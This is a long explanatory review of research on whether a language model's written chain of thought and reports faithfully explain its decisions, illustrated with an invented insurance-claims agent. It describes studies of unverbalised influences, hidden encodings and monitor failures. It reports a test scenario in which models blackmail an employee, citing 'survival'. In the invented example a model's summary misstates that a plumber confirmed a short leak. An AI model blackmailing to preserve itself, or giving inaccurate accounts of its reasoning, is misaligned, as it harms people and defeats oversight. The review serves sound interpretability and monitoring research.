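# How far a language model's own written record explains its actions

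## What record does a multi-step pipeline leave, and when is it faithful?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Many AI systems now use one for long tasks, in which it reads files, reasons in writing, calls other programs, and later resumes work from its own notes. If someone then asks why the system refused a loan or deleted a folder, what the model wrote is often the only evidence. Researchers define faithfulness as the degree to which a written account reflects what actually produced the answer or action. The wording of an account alone doesn't show how faithful it is.

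People already rely on these accounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on chain of thought, the text a model writes between receiving a task and giving its answer. Using GPT-4o as the classifier, they counted 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, whose method or safety argument would fail if that text did not reflect the model's computation.

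### How the text comes about

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, and the program running the network picks one. The program adds this token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats. The model's input for each new token therefore includes what it has already written.

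Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a school problem about finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model first writes that the squares add up to 169, then that the third side is 13 cm, then that the perimeter is 30 cm. When the model adds up the sides, the 13 is already in its input, along with the 5 and the 12, so it can use the number without working it out again. The text would look the same if the model had worked it out again anyway, or had recalled the whole triangle from training.

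The architecture of most language models is a reason to expect that the text they write is part of their computation. These models are Transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers and compute numbers called activations along the way. Activations from the upper layers cannot return to the lower ones inside the network, so the model can only feed results back by writing a token and reading it in again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory.

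*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the argument. It defines "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a system can perform between two points that a person could read. For a Transformer with L layers, activation vectors of size D and a text of T tokens, this depth grows as L(log T + log D), so a longer text adds very little to it. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper bounds range from 4,490 elementary steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. A network may not use all these steps effectively, but thousands of sequential steps, with much more computation in parallel, could be ample for an ordinary judgement. The argument therefore gives some confidence in the chain of thought on long, hard problems, and much less on decisions a model could make without writing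 out its reasoning.

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The controller, the ordinary code around the model, sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a closing message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the controller runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The model's input therefore comes to include both its own earlier writing and the tool results, which are environment output that the model did not write.

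The text grows with every round, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the agent uses compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a form in which the company's model Claude summarizes the older turns, either when the developer requests it or automatically once the text reaches a set length. The developer can also keep recent turns word for word. Codex used to work from a plain-language summary too, but according to Bolin, it now receives a shortened list that includes an encrypted item the user cannot read.

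### An insurance claim and the texts it leaves

An invented insurer, for example, handles water damage claims with a loop of this kind. A customer claims 8,400 euros for a kitchen. The file holds the claim form, the policy, a plumber's report and an email from the broker who sold the policy. The policy excludes leaks lasting more than 14 days. The plumber found a failed joint under the sink and staining on the cabinet floor, but did not say when the leak began. In the email, the broker mentions that the family has been with the company for twenty years and that a quick settlement would be welcome.

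The controller gives these documents to a model, which reasons in writing and then produces a list of facts:

- policy in force: yes
- cause: failed joint
- duration of leak: under 14 days
- damage: 8,400 euros

The controller passes the list to a rule program, which is conventional software that applies the policy conditions. The program subtracts the 500 euros that the customer must pay and returns "eligible, 7,900 euros". If the duration had been over 14 days, it would have returned "excluded", and the controller would have blocked any payment. Given this result, the model can pay, ask for more evidence or refer the claim to a human adjuster. It pays and writes a report for the claims department. Three weeks later, the customer sends a second invoice, for the floor. By now the controller has compacted the history, so the model continues from its own summary, which includes the words "short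 leak, confirmed by plumber" even though the plumber never confirmed this.

Six kinds of text remain from all this.

| Text | Who writes it | Purpose | What reads it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | Working out the facts and the action | Later model calls, if the settings keep it |
| Fact list | The model | Input for the rule program | The rule program and later model calls |
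| Compaction summary | A model, usually the one doing the task | Making room in the context window | Every later model call |
| Displayed summary | A separate model at the provider, or the provider's own software | Showing customers a condensed chain of thought | People only |
| Final report | The model | Informing staff and the customer | People, and later calls in the same conversation |
| Event log | The controller | Keeping calls, inputs and outputs for checking | Auditors and their programs |

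The displayed summary is a condensed version of the chain of thought, though it is easy to mistake for the original because it usually appears in the same place on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model doing the task never receives it. Many of the company's recent models show no summary by default. The full reasoning travels between the customer's program and Anthropic's servers in encrypted form, so if the insurer's staff edited the displayed summary before the next step, the edit would not change how the model handled the claim. The summary may well be accurate, but condensing may lose details in addition to any the raw text left out.

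The raw chain of thought does not always survive from one step to the next, either. OpenAI also withholds the raw text from customers. According to its documentation, by default models released before GPT-5.6 did not see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. The GPT-5.6 family does, as long as the developer stays within that family. Someone investigating the second invoice would have to know which applied, because the model might have had either its original reasoning about the missing date or only the finished list or summary.

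The controller writes the event log without the model's involvement. If it does so properly, the log shows which documents went in, which list came out, what the rule program returned and when the money was sent. The only reasons in the log are those in any model-written text it stores. The log is still very useful for checking the other texts. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) points out that an evaluator can replay the logged tool calls and compare the results with the model's account of its intermediate steps. If a final report includes the sentence "I checked the policy dates" but the log shows no such check, the evaluator can reject that claim.

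### Faithful or merely plausible

Most of this literature takes its definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which discusses methods for explaining the decisions of language software in general and was written before chain of thought became common. The paper defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a separate component that produces a text for each decision. Its explanations will sound right because it learned from explanations people wrote, but nothing makes them reflect how the decision was made.

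Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the program reasoned, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. The claims manager at the insurer is in a similar position. She reads in the final report that a joint failed, that the policy covers sudden leaks and that the company therefore paid. That is a good reason to pay, but the model could have written the same sentences after weighing the plumber's findings or after reacting to the broker's email. She can't tell which happened from how sensible the report sounds.

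This is why they advise keeping human judgement out of the measurement of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Knowing the correct answer to the task doesn't help either, because a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one, and a scorer who knows the correct answer will tend to reward an explanation that fits it.

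Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and on some inputs it will not match the computation. A critic can nearly always find such an input. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their graded view, and adds that any check must be able to refute the explanation. Barez and colleagues likewise do not require a chain of thought to mention every internal operation, but it must identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision.

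### Four questions about one record

Even leaving plausibility aside, "is it faithful?" combines several questions that need different tests: whether the answer depends on the text, whether the text is complete, whether it means what it appears to mean, and whether it lets an observer predict what the system will do.

Causal dependence is the simplest to state: someone changes the written step, and the answer changes. At the insurer, an engineer can replace "under 14 days" with "over 14 days" in the fact list and run the rest again. The rule program returns "excluded" and no money moves. The fact list passes. The final report cannot pass, because the model wrote it after the payment. For the chain of thought one would have to try it. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with its negation and seeing whether the answer stays the same, in which case the statement was idle. (They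 call this property causal relevance, and reserve "causal dependence" for the further requirement that the conclusion rest on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.)

A decision can agree with a text without depending on it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests a set-up close to the insurer's. A model writes an intermediate structure and then its own decision, while a fixed procedure computes the decision that the structure implies. Self-consistency is the share of cases in which the two decisions match. A model could score perfectly on this measure by deciding straight from the documents and writing a structure to fit. The paper's stricter measure also changes the structure, and counts only the cases in which the model's decision matches the implied one both before and after the change. In the insurer's pipeline, the rule program must use the fact list because it receives nothing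 else, but the model still sees the whole file when it picks an action, so it might pay, ask or refer for reasons that don't come from the list.

An account is complete if it includes every factor that affected the outcome. Suppose the model wrote "under 14 days" in the fact list because of the broker's email, and would have written "unknown" without it. The list passes the dependence test, because changing that entry stops the payment, but it is incomplete, because it omits the email.

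Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give definitions precise enough to show how these properties come apart. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and require three things of a faithful text:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the text.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This quantity is the further reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing the prompt as well.
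- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the text changes the answer.

Suppose the claims in a large batch are identical except that half contain the broker's email. The model writes the same chain of thought for all of them, but pays the claims with the email and refers the others to an adjuster. Someone who reads only the chain of thought has a 50% chance of guessing the action, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. Reading the documents as well removes all the uncertainty, so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely outcomes. Some of the documents' influence on the action is therefore missing from the chain of thought.

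The result changes if the email acts earlier, tipping the model into writing "under 14 days", and everything afterwards follows from that entry. Someone who knows the entry can then predict the payment, and the documents add nothing to the prediction. I(P; A | C) is now zero, so the record counts as complete by the formula of Jia and colleagues, although no reader would discover from it that a broker's email had decided the matter. The formula measures whether information bypassed the text, whereas completeness in the everyday sense, which is close to that of Barez and colleagues, requires the text to disclose where the information came from.

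Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that hints planted in a prompt can change a model's answer by way of the chain of thought even when the chain of thought never mentions them. They conclude that leaving out the hint makes the chain of thought incomplete but does not by itself prove it unfaithful. Their point holds for someone who wants to stop bad payments by checking the fact list, because the list does control the payment. But the list does not help an auditor looking for favouritism towards certain brokers, whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

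A record can also be complete but have no effect on the action. If the insurer asks the model for a full statement of reasons after paying, the statement may include everything that mattered, including the staining, the missing date, the twenty years of custom and the broker's wish for speed. But editing that statement could not have changed the payment, because it had already gone through. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their three properties as logically independent and require all of them.

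A text can affect the computation and still mislead readers about what it means. Suppose the model enters "under 14 days" whenever a file gives no starting date. The rule program uses the entry, so an engineer who changes it will change the outcome. But a claims manager reads it as a finding about the leak, when it only means that no date was found. Barez and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case from mathematics. A model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and reaches the right perimeter without mentioning the correction. Someone who followed the written steps literally would get a different answer.

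*Beyond Semantics* (2025) raises this doubt about models that write long chains of thought in general. The text improves their performance, and readers make the further assumption that it means the same to the model as it does to them, which is hard to check in large models. *Position* (2025) argues against calling such tokens thoughts at all, because the habit is wishful and creates false confidence. There is some evidence for the doubt. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. However, that result concerns training and doesn't show that the words in any given chain of thought are meaningless. A reader can still check an entry such as "damage: 8,400 euros" against the claim form.

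Whether the steps are correct is also a separate question. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another, and note that a trace can faithfully reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong. Barez and colleagues list soundness, nearly the same property, among their conditions for a faithful explanation, though they concede that a model may itself reason incorrectly. It seems better to leave soundness out of the definition of faithfulness. If the model overlooked the staining and its chain of thought shows this, the insurer has an accurate record of a bad decision.

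A final test is whether the account helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs, which researchers call simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer is a person or another language model. Simulatability is attractive because it can be scored without examining the network's internals. At the insurer, the final report gives the failed joint and the short leak as the reasons for paying. If those were the reasons, the same file without the broker's email should lead to the same payment. An engineer can remove the email and run the file again. If the model now refers the claim to an adjuster, the report has failed the test, even if it read well.

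Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an account can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it and would do better at their task, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. If most of this broker's customers had burst pipes, a report that always gave "sudden leak" as the reason would predict payment quite well, as long as the mix of claims stayed the same.

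Results are mixed on whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question and explains its answer, and a separate model uses the explanation to guess the first model's response to a related case. The explanations improved the guesses for every model in the study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such benefit for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, with five models guessing. Explanations from versions with additional training helped the weaker guessers and misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific statements about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong.

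Different material probably explains part of this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* drew its related cases from existing data, such as heart-disease records, whereas *Would this change your answer?* looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. A list of sensible reasons predicts a model's behaviour well wherever the model behaves sensibly. So the insurer's final report could be a decent guide to hundreds of routine claims but fail on the one with the broker's email in the file.

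## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but that order alone doesn't show that the text influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set out four tests of whether it did, and later work still builds on them. But the paper's numerical results are out of date. They come from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the values a network adjusts in training), whose chains of thought averaged four sentences, whereas newer models often write hundreds.

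### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

A model might settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to suit it. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and asked the model for an immediate answer each time. If a four-sentence chain leads to the same answer after one sentence as after all four, the last three sentences didn't change the answer. Results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

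They also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error, and the original model carried on from there. In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model worked out 6%, found no such option, and picked 4.67% from the list. The eight question sets ranked in almost the same order as they had when the reasoning was cut short. On a scale where 0 means that the answer never changed, the algebra problems scored 0.52 and the easiest science questions 0.07.

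A model whose answers move under these two tests is using its text somehow, but perhaps not through what the words say. Every extra token gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is. Lanham and colleagues therefore replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest real one. Accuracy did not rise, so the extra computation alone could not explain why writing helped. (Later researchers have put the dots to another use. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, put a single "..." in place of the text and count the text as unfaithful if the answer stays the same, which makes it a test of dependence.)

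The remaining possibility was that the written steps contained a hidden code, using word choice or punctuation to carry information that a reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues tested this by having a model reword the steps without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on nearly all the datasets, which is evidence against any code that relies on exact phrasing.

A model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when the reasoning does little to improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by one percentage point, but only the algebra questions showed a stronger dependence on the text. On a sentence-completion task, the reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, so it affected the answers there too.

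Larger models depended less on their text. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing more often than the 175-billion one did. Lanham and colleagues also tested sums of 2 to 16 numbers and found that writing had less effect when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This is probably because a model that can do a task without writing relies less on the text, so a better model can leave a less informative record of the same task. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that the finding came from a single family of proprietary models. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent way to see how the models reached their answers. Nobody has solved this second problem, and according to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), every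 current measure of faithfulness is still a proxy.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Cutting the text short can hide a sentence's effect if the decisive calculation always comes near the end. A model that has to answer before then will get the question wrong, so the earlier sentence that led to the calculation will seem to have had no effect. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the model finish. The paper studied a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Its chains of thought averaged 144 sentences.

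To measure a sentence Sᵢ, they keep everything before it, delete the sentence itself, and have the model write on to a final answer 100 times. Each of these continuations opens with some replacement sentence Tᵢ. They do the same 100 times with Sᵢ left in place, and compare the two sets of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A stands for the answers with the sentence kept and A′ for the answers with it replaced. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ restricts the comparison to replacements that differ in meaning from the original, as measured by a program that scores sentence similarity. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all answers a. It is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different.

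Suppose that the model handling the kitchen claim writes "The joint probably failed recently." With this sentence kept, 80 of 100 continuations end in payment and 20 in referral to an adjuster. With the sentence deleted, 62 end in payment and 38 in referral. But 40 of those continuations begin by making the same point in other words, and 32 of the 40 pay. The other 60 split evenly, 30 to 30. The importance of the sentence is therefore

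0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

Using all 100 continuations would have given only 0.09, because in many of them the model had simply put the idea back.

When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer early, calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, sentences that stated a plan or questioned earlier work ranked above calculations and recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20, and over the next few sentences its chance of reaching the right answer fell. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, and the model later worked out that it had wrongly counted a leading zero. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would have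 missed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, studies how models reintroduce ideas that an experimenter removes. The group kept resampling until an idea was also absent from the rest of the text, then measured its effect. One scenario gives a model the means to blackmail an employee of a fictional company. In the runs that ended in blackmail, the four models tested sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Getting rid of this idea took only one to four attempts, and removing it shifted the outcomes by a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, far below the 0.22 of the insurance example. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. An investigator who read only the text could easily have named self-preservation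 as the cause.

Macar and colleagues also found that an edit's effect depends on where the text comes from. Sentences they wrote by hand to discourage blackmail, or borrowed from other contexts, had small and unstable effects. Sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at that point reduced blackmail much more, and in some cases stopped it altogether. A model may treat a sentence it didn't write as an error and correct it. Tests that insert outside text, including the 2023 tests that planted mistakes, may therefore make a chain of thought look less influential than it is.

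### Whether a reader can spot the steps that matter

If a few sentences have most of the effect on the answer, an auditor would like to find them by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether this is possible. They measure a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). The advantage is the chance of reaching the model's original answer once the step is in place, minus the chance just before it. In the insurance example this is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18. Unlike the divergence, it shows whether the step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1.

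Researchers collected answers to 180 mathematics problems from three small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and resampled 50 times from every step. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for the smallest model when it worked without its long reasoning mode. They were also hard to recognize. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to check whether it had made an error. One check had no effect, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

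Du and colleagues then asked language models to act as judges and rate the steps from the text alone. They scored each judge by how many of the consequential steps it found and how many of its picks were right. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the measured advantages are estimates. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right answers. The difference may be partly an artefact, since the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the answer. The study included no human judges, so applying the result to human auditors is an extrapolation, but many monitoring schemes use this kind of automated reader.

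The answer can depend on a step even if that step has no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a long logical expression. It will get the right result from any point in its text, so no single step improves its chances. But if it had written a wrong value for one part, the final answer might well have been wrong too. The same would be true of an agent that subtracted the 500 euros the customer has to pay. Nearly every continuation would include the subtraction, so writing it down doesn't improve the odds, but changing the amount to 800 could change the payment. Advantage shows where the outcome was still open. To find out whether later steps use an earlier one, an engineer has to change the earlier step's content.

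This distinction also affects how to read another of their findings. With the long reasoning mode on, the right answer was more likely than not from the first step in 61% of solutions, up from 24% with it off. In those solutions the model would probably reach the right answer, but it may still have needed the written steps to do so. Probes would be needed to tell whether it already holds the answer internally.

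### Inserted steps and altered conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied the editing approach to models that write a long draft and then a separate, shorter answer. They tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 198 graduate-level science questions and 88 simpler factual questions.

In one experiment, researchers inserted a misleading step into the draft. The step might restate the answer options with the letters shifted, so that the old option A became B, or restate the model's chosen option with a mistake in it. The model could acceptably continue by pointing out the error and keeping its conclusion, or by accepting the step and changing its conclusion to fit. The six models did one or the other in 46% to 58% of cases on the science questions and 49% to 68% on the factual questions.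 They did so more often when the inserted step was presented as a revision instead of ordinary reasoning. For the model QwQ, this raised the rate for shifted letters on the science questions from 40% to 69%.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the draft's conclusion and checked whether the final answer matched it. They either added a bare statement that another option was correct or had another model write a reasoned case for it. QwQ's final answer matched the altered conclusion in only 20% of the science cases and 13% of the factual ones. The highest rates for any model were 46% and 82%. For most of the models, about 30% of the answers to the science questions also changed depending on whether the model wrote an explanation after the draft or answered immediately. The explanation was therefore part of how these models reached their answers, and an auditor who had only the draft would miss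 it.

A low score here isn't necessarily a fault. If a draft argues for B over several pages and then ends with an unsupported "the correct answer is C", a model that answers B has arguably followed the draft better than one that answers C. Xiong and colleagues accept that ignoring the conclusion can improve accuracy, but they wanted to know whether someone could control the answer through the draft. The scores are discouraging for that purpose. They are weaker evidence about unedited drafts, because Macar and colleagues found that models are likely to override inserted text.

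### Tasks that are too hard without writing

These experiments suggest that models depend on their text mainly when a task is hard for them. This is a reason for confidence in the written steps if, as the argument from necessity holds, long computations have to pass through the text.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimates the limit on a model's unwritten steps from its design. Among models with public weights, this limit mostly follows the number of layers and appears to have grown slowly in recent years. The measure deliberately ignores ordinary later training, so it can't show whether a model has learned to do more with the same layers.

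Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a reason why earlier experiments had caught models omitting important influences from their written steps. As *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument, those models could have answered without writing, so the text might have been a justification added afterwards. When a model needs the text, Emmons and colleagues argued, an observer can follow what it is doing. In their own experiments where models needed the text, observers succeeded every time or nearly so.

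METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently reached a similar result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It started from a cue test, which gives a model a question that is too hard for it and a clue to the answer. If the model answers correctly, it has presumably used the clue. This inference is unreliable for multiple-choice questions: without any clue, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly answered 16 of 52 questions on a second attempt after failing them on the first. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had failed ten times out of ten.

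METR also varied how hard the clues were to decode. Some of its 131 clues stated the answer, while others hid it behind a calculation or a puzzle in an email. To find out which clues the models could decode only by writing out steps, METR asked each model to decode the clue immediately, with no chain of thought. It then looked at 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues that the models could not decode that way. The model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of decoding it in only three of these runs, and even then it may have solved the problem without the clue.

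This result depends heavily on the standard METR used. If the clue leads to 7 + 8 × 2, a model passes by writing out that calculation, even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on the difficult clues. They wrote out the necessary calculation but often did not honestly state its source.

METR also asked whether an observer could tell from the text that a model had used a clue. OpenAI's o3, given the question and the chain of thought but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well with clues that needed no writing. But the prompts for the runs with a clue used problems the model could not solve and strongly instructed it to use the clue, while the other runs used problems it could solve. The observer may have picked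 up on such differences. METR expects the text to be much less informative about simple influences, such as a job applicant's ethnicity.

Bürger and colleagues show that a model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out facts that influenced that answer. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one attribute at a time and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought. If a model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the record and in 40% without it, sex must have made a difference in at least (50 − 40)/50, or a fifth, of the correct runs. In the real data, this lower bound averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry called "query on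 thyroxine". The model almost never used either attribute in its written reasoning, although it sometimes repeated one when listing the patient's details.

One possible explanation is that the model needs writing for part of the diagnosis, such as converting laboratory values, and takes the patient's sex into account separately at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought written without the attribute (the patient's sex or the thyroxine entry), cut them off where the answer had settled, added the attribute to the record and asked for the diagnosis. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the writing of the text, even though a reader could not see it there.

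Macar and colleagues observed how this can happen by taking sentences from chains of thought that were influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and putting them into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Each sentence made that answer slightly more likely, and the effects added up.

This result probably differs from METR's because the writing was needed for different things. METR's models had to work out the clue itself in several written steps, whereas in the thyroid cases the patient's sex only biased steps about something else. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a factor will become visible once a model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, but they have not yet tested this, and their models had at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, the insurer could expect to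 see a comparison of dates across four documents in the chain of thought, but the broker's email might make each sentence a little more favourable to the customer without ever being mentioned.

### Working state and explanation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy for text that drives an answer without explaining it. It compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read a whiteboard and add one word to it. They would write whatever helps them in the next interval, which might be a bare result, an abbreviation or a private sign. Levy and colleagues argue that the chain of thought is likewise working state, the information a process needs in order to continue. It doesn't have to describe how the model arrived at that information, and many different computations could have produced the same text.

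Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The program reads the numbers so far, combines them and adds the next:

1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42

Calculating 42 requires all the earlier numbers in the list, since 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, but the list does not include the rule for combining them. A version that computed two numbers per round and wrote down only the second would record even less of the same work.

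The program could also add 10 to every number before writing it down, and subtract 10 again whenever it reads one:

11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52

The program would still report 42 as its answer. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know about the code changes the 24 to 25. The program now reads that number as 15 instead of 14 and reports 44. The answer depends on the written number, so the list passes the test of causal dependence, but the engineer would be wrong to think that the fifth number in the calculation was 24. Rewording would not expose the code either, because a careful paraphrase keeps the numbers as they are. The paraphrasing test of 2023 is therefore evidence against codes in the phrasing, but not against words or numbers that the model uses in an unusual sense.

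The example proves that an answer can depend on written steps that don't carry their usual meaning, but not that this happens in ordinary language models. Levy and colleagues say without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation of the computation, but the studies they cite support a weaker claim, that the text is often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They also mention a reason to expect the words to keep roughly their usual meaning. Models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language, and an elaborate private code would go against that training or require extra computation. In the binary-digit problem, for instance, the plan to convert to decimal led to a conversion, and the conflict between 19 and 20 led to checks of the arithmetic.

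An edit can test whether the model uses a step's meaning, as well as whether the answer depends on that step, if the experimenter predicts what the new answer should be. In Lanham and colleagues' example, when 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, as it should if it had read the number in the usual way. The shifted letters in the thinking drafts are another such test. When the shift appeared as ordinary reasoning, the six models responded as its meaning required in only 29% to 46% of the science cases. Experimenters can make such predictions for numbers, labels and dates. It is much less clear how rewording a sentence like "a quick settlement seems reasonable here" should change the payment, so it is much harder to show that the model uses the sentence as the claims manager reads it.

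## Does the reasoning mention what moved the answer?

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on what the model wrote, but it can't reveal what the model left out. If nobody at the insurer knew about the broker's email, they couldn't discover it by editing the written steps. Researchers use a cue test to look for omissions.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a typical version:

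1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the experimenter concludes that the hint influenced the model. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought from step 2 and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

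The score is the share of influenced cases in which the judge finds an acknowledgement. Researchers usually call it "faithfulness", but it measures only how often the model verbalises one known factor (states in its chain of thought that the factor influenced the answer).

Step 3 can go wrong because models don't always give the same answer twice. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness or small differences in wording changed about 1% to 5% of answers, while most of their cues changed 10% to 30%. With a weak cue, a good part of the answers counted as "influenced" could have changed by chance, so the reasoning would have had no influence to mention in those cases.

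Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose 2025 results are the starting point for most later work, corrected for this. They estimated the number of accidents from the answers that moved to an option nobody had hinted at. Suppose a question has n options, a share p of the answers moves to the hinted option, and a share q moves to some other new option. If accidental changes spread evenly over the options, the fraction of switches that the hint really caused is

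α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

The corrected score is the raw score divided by α. For example, if hints are added to 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers might change to the hinted option and 60 to one of the other two. Those 60 changes average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 200 would have changed to the hinted option anyway, and α is 170/200, or 0.85. If 68 of the 200 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the raw score is 34% and the corrected score is 40%.

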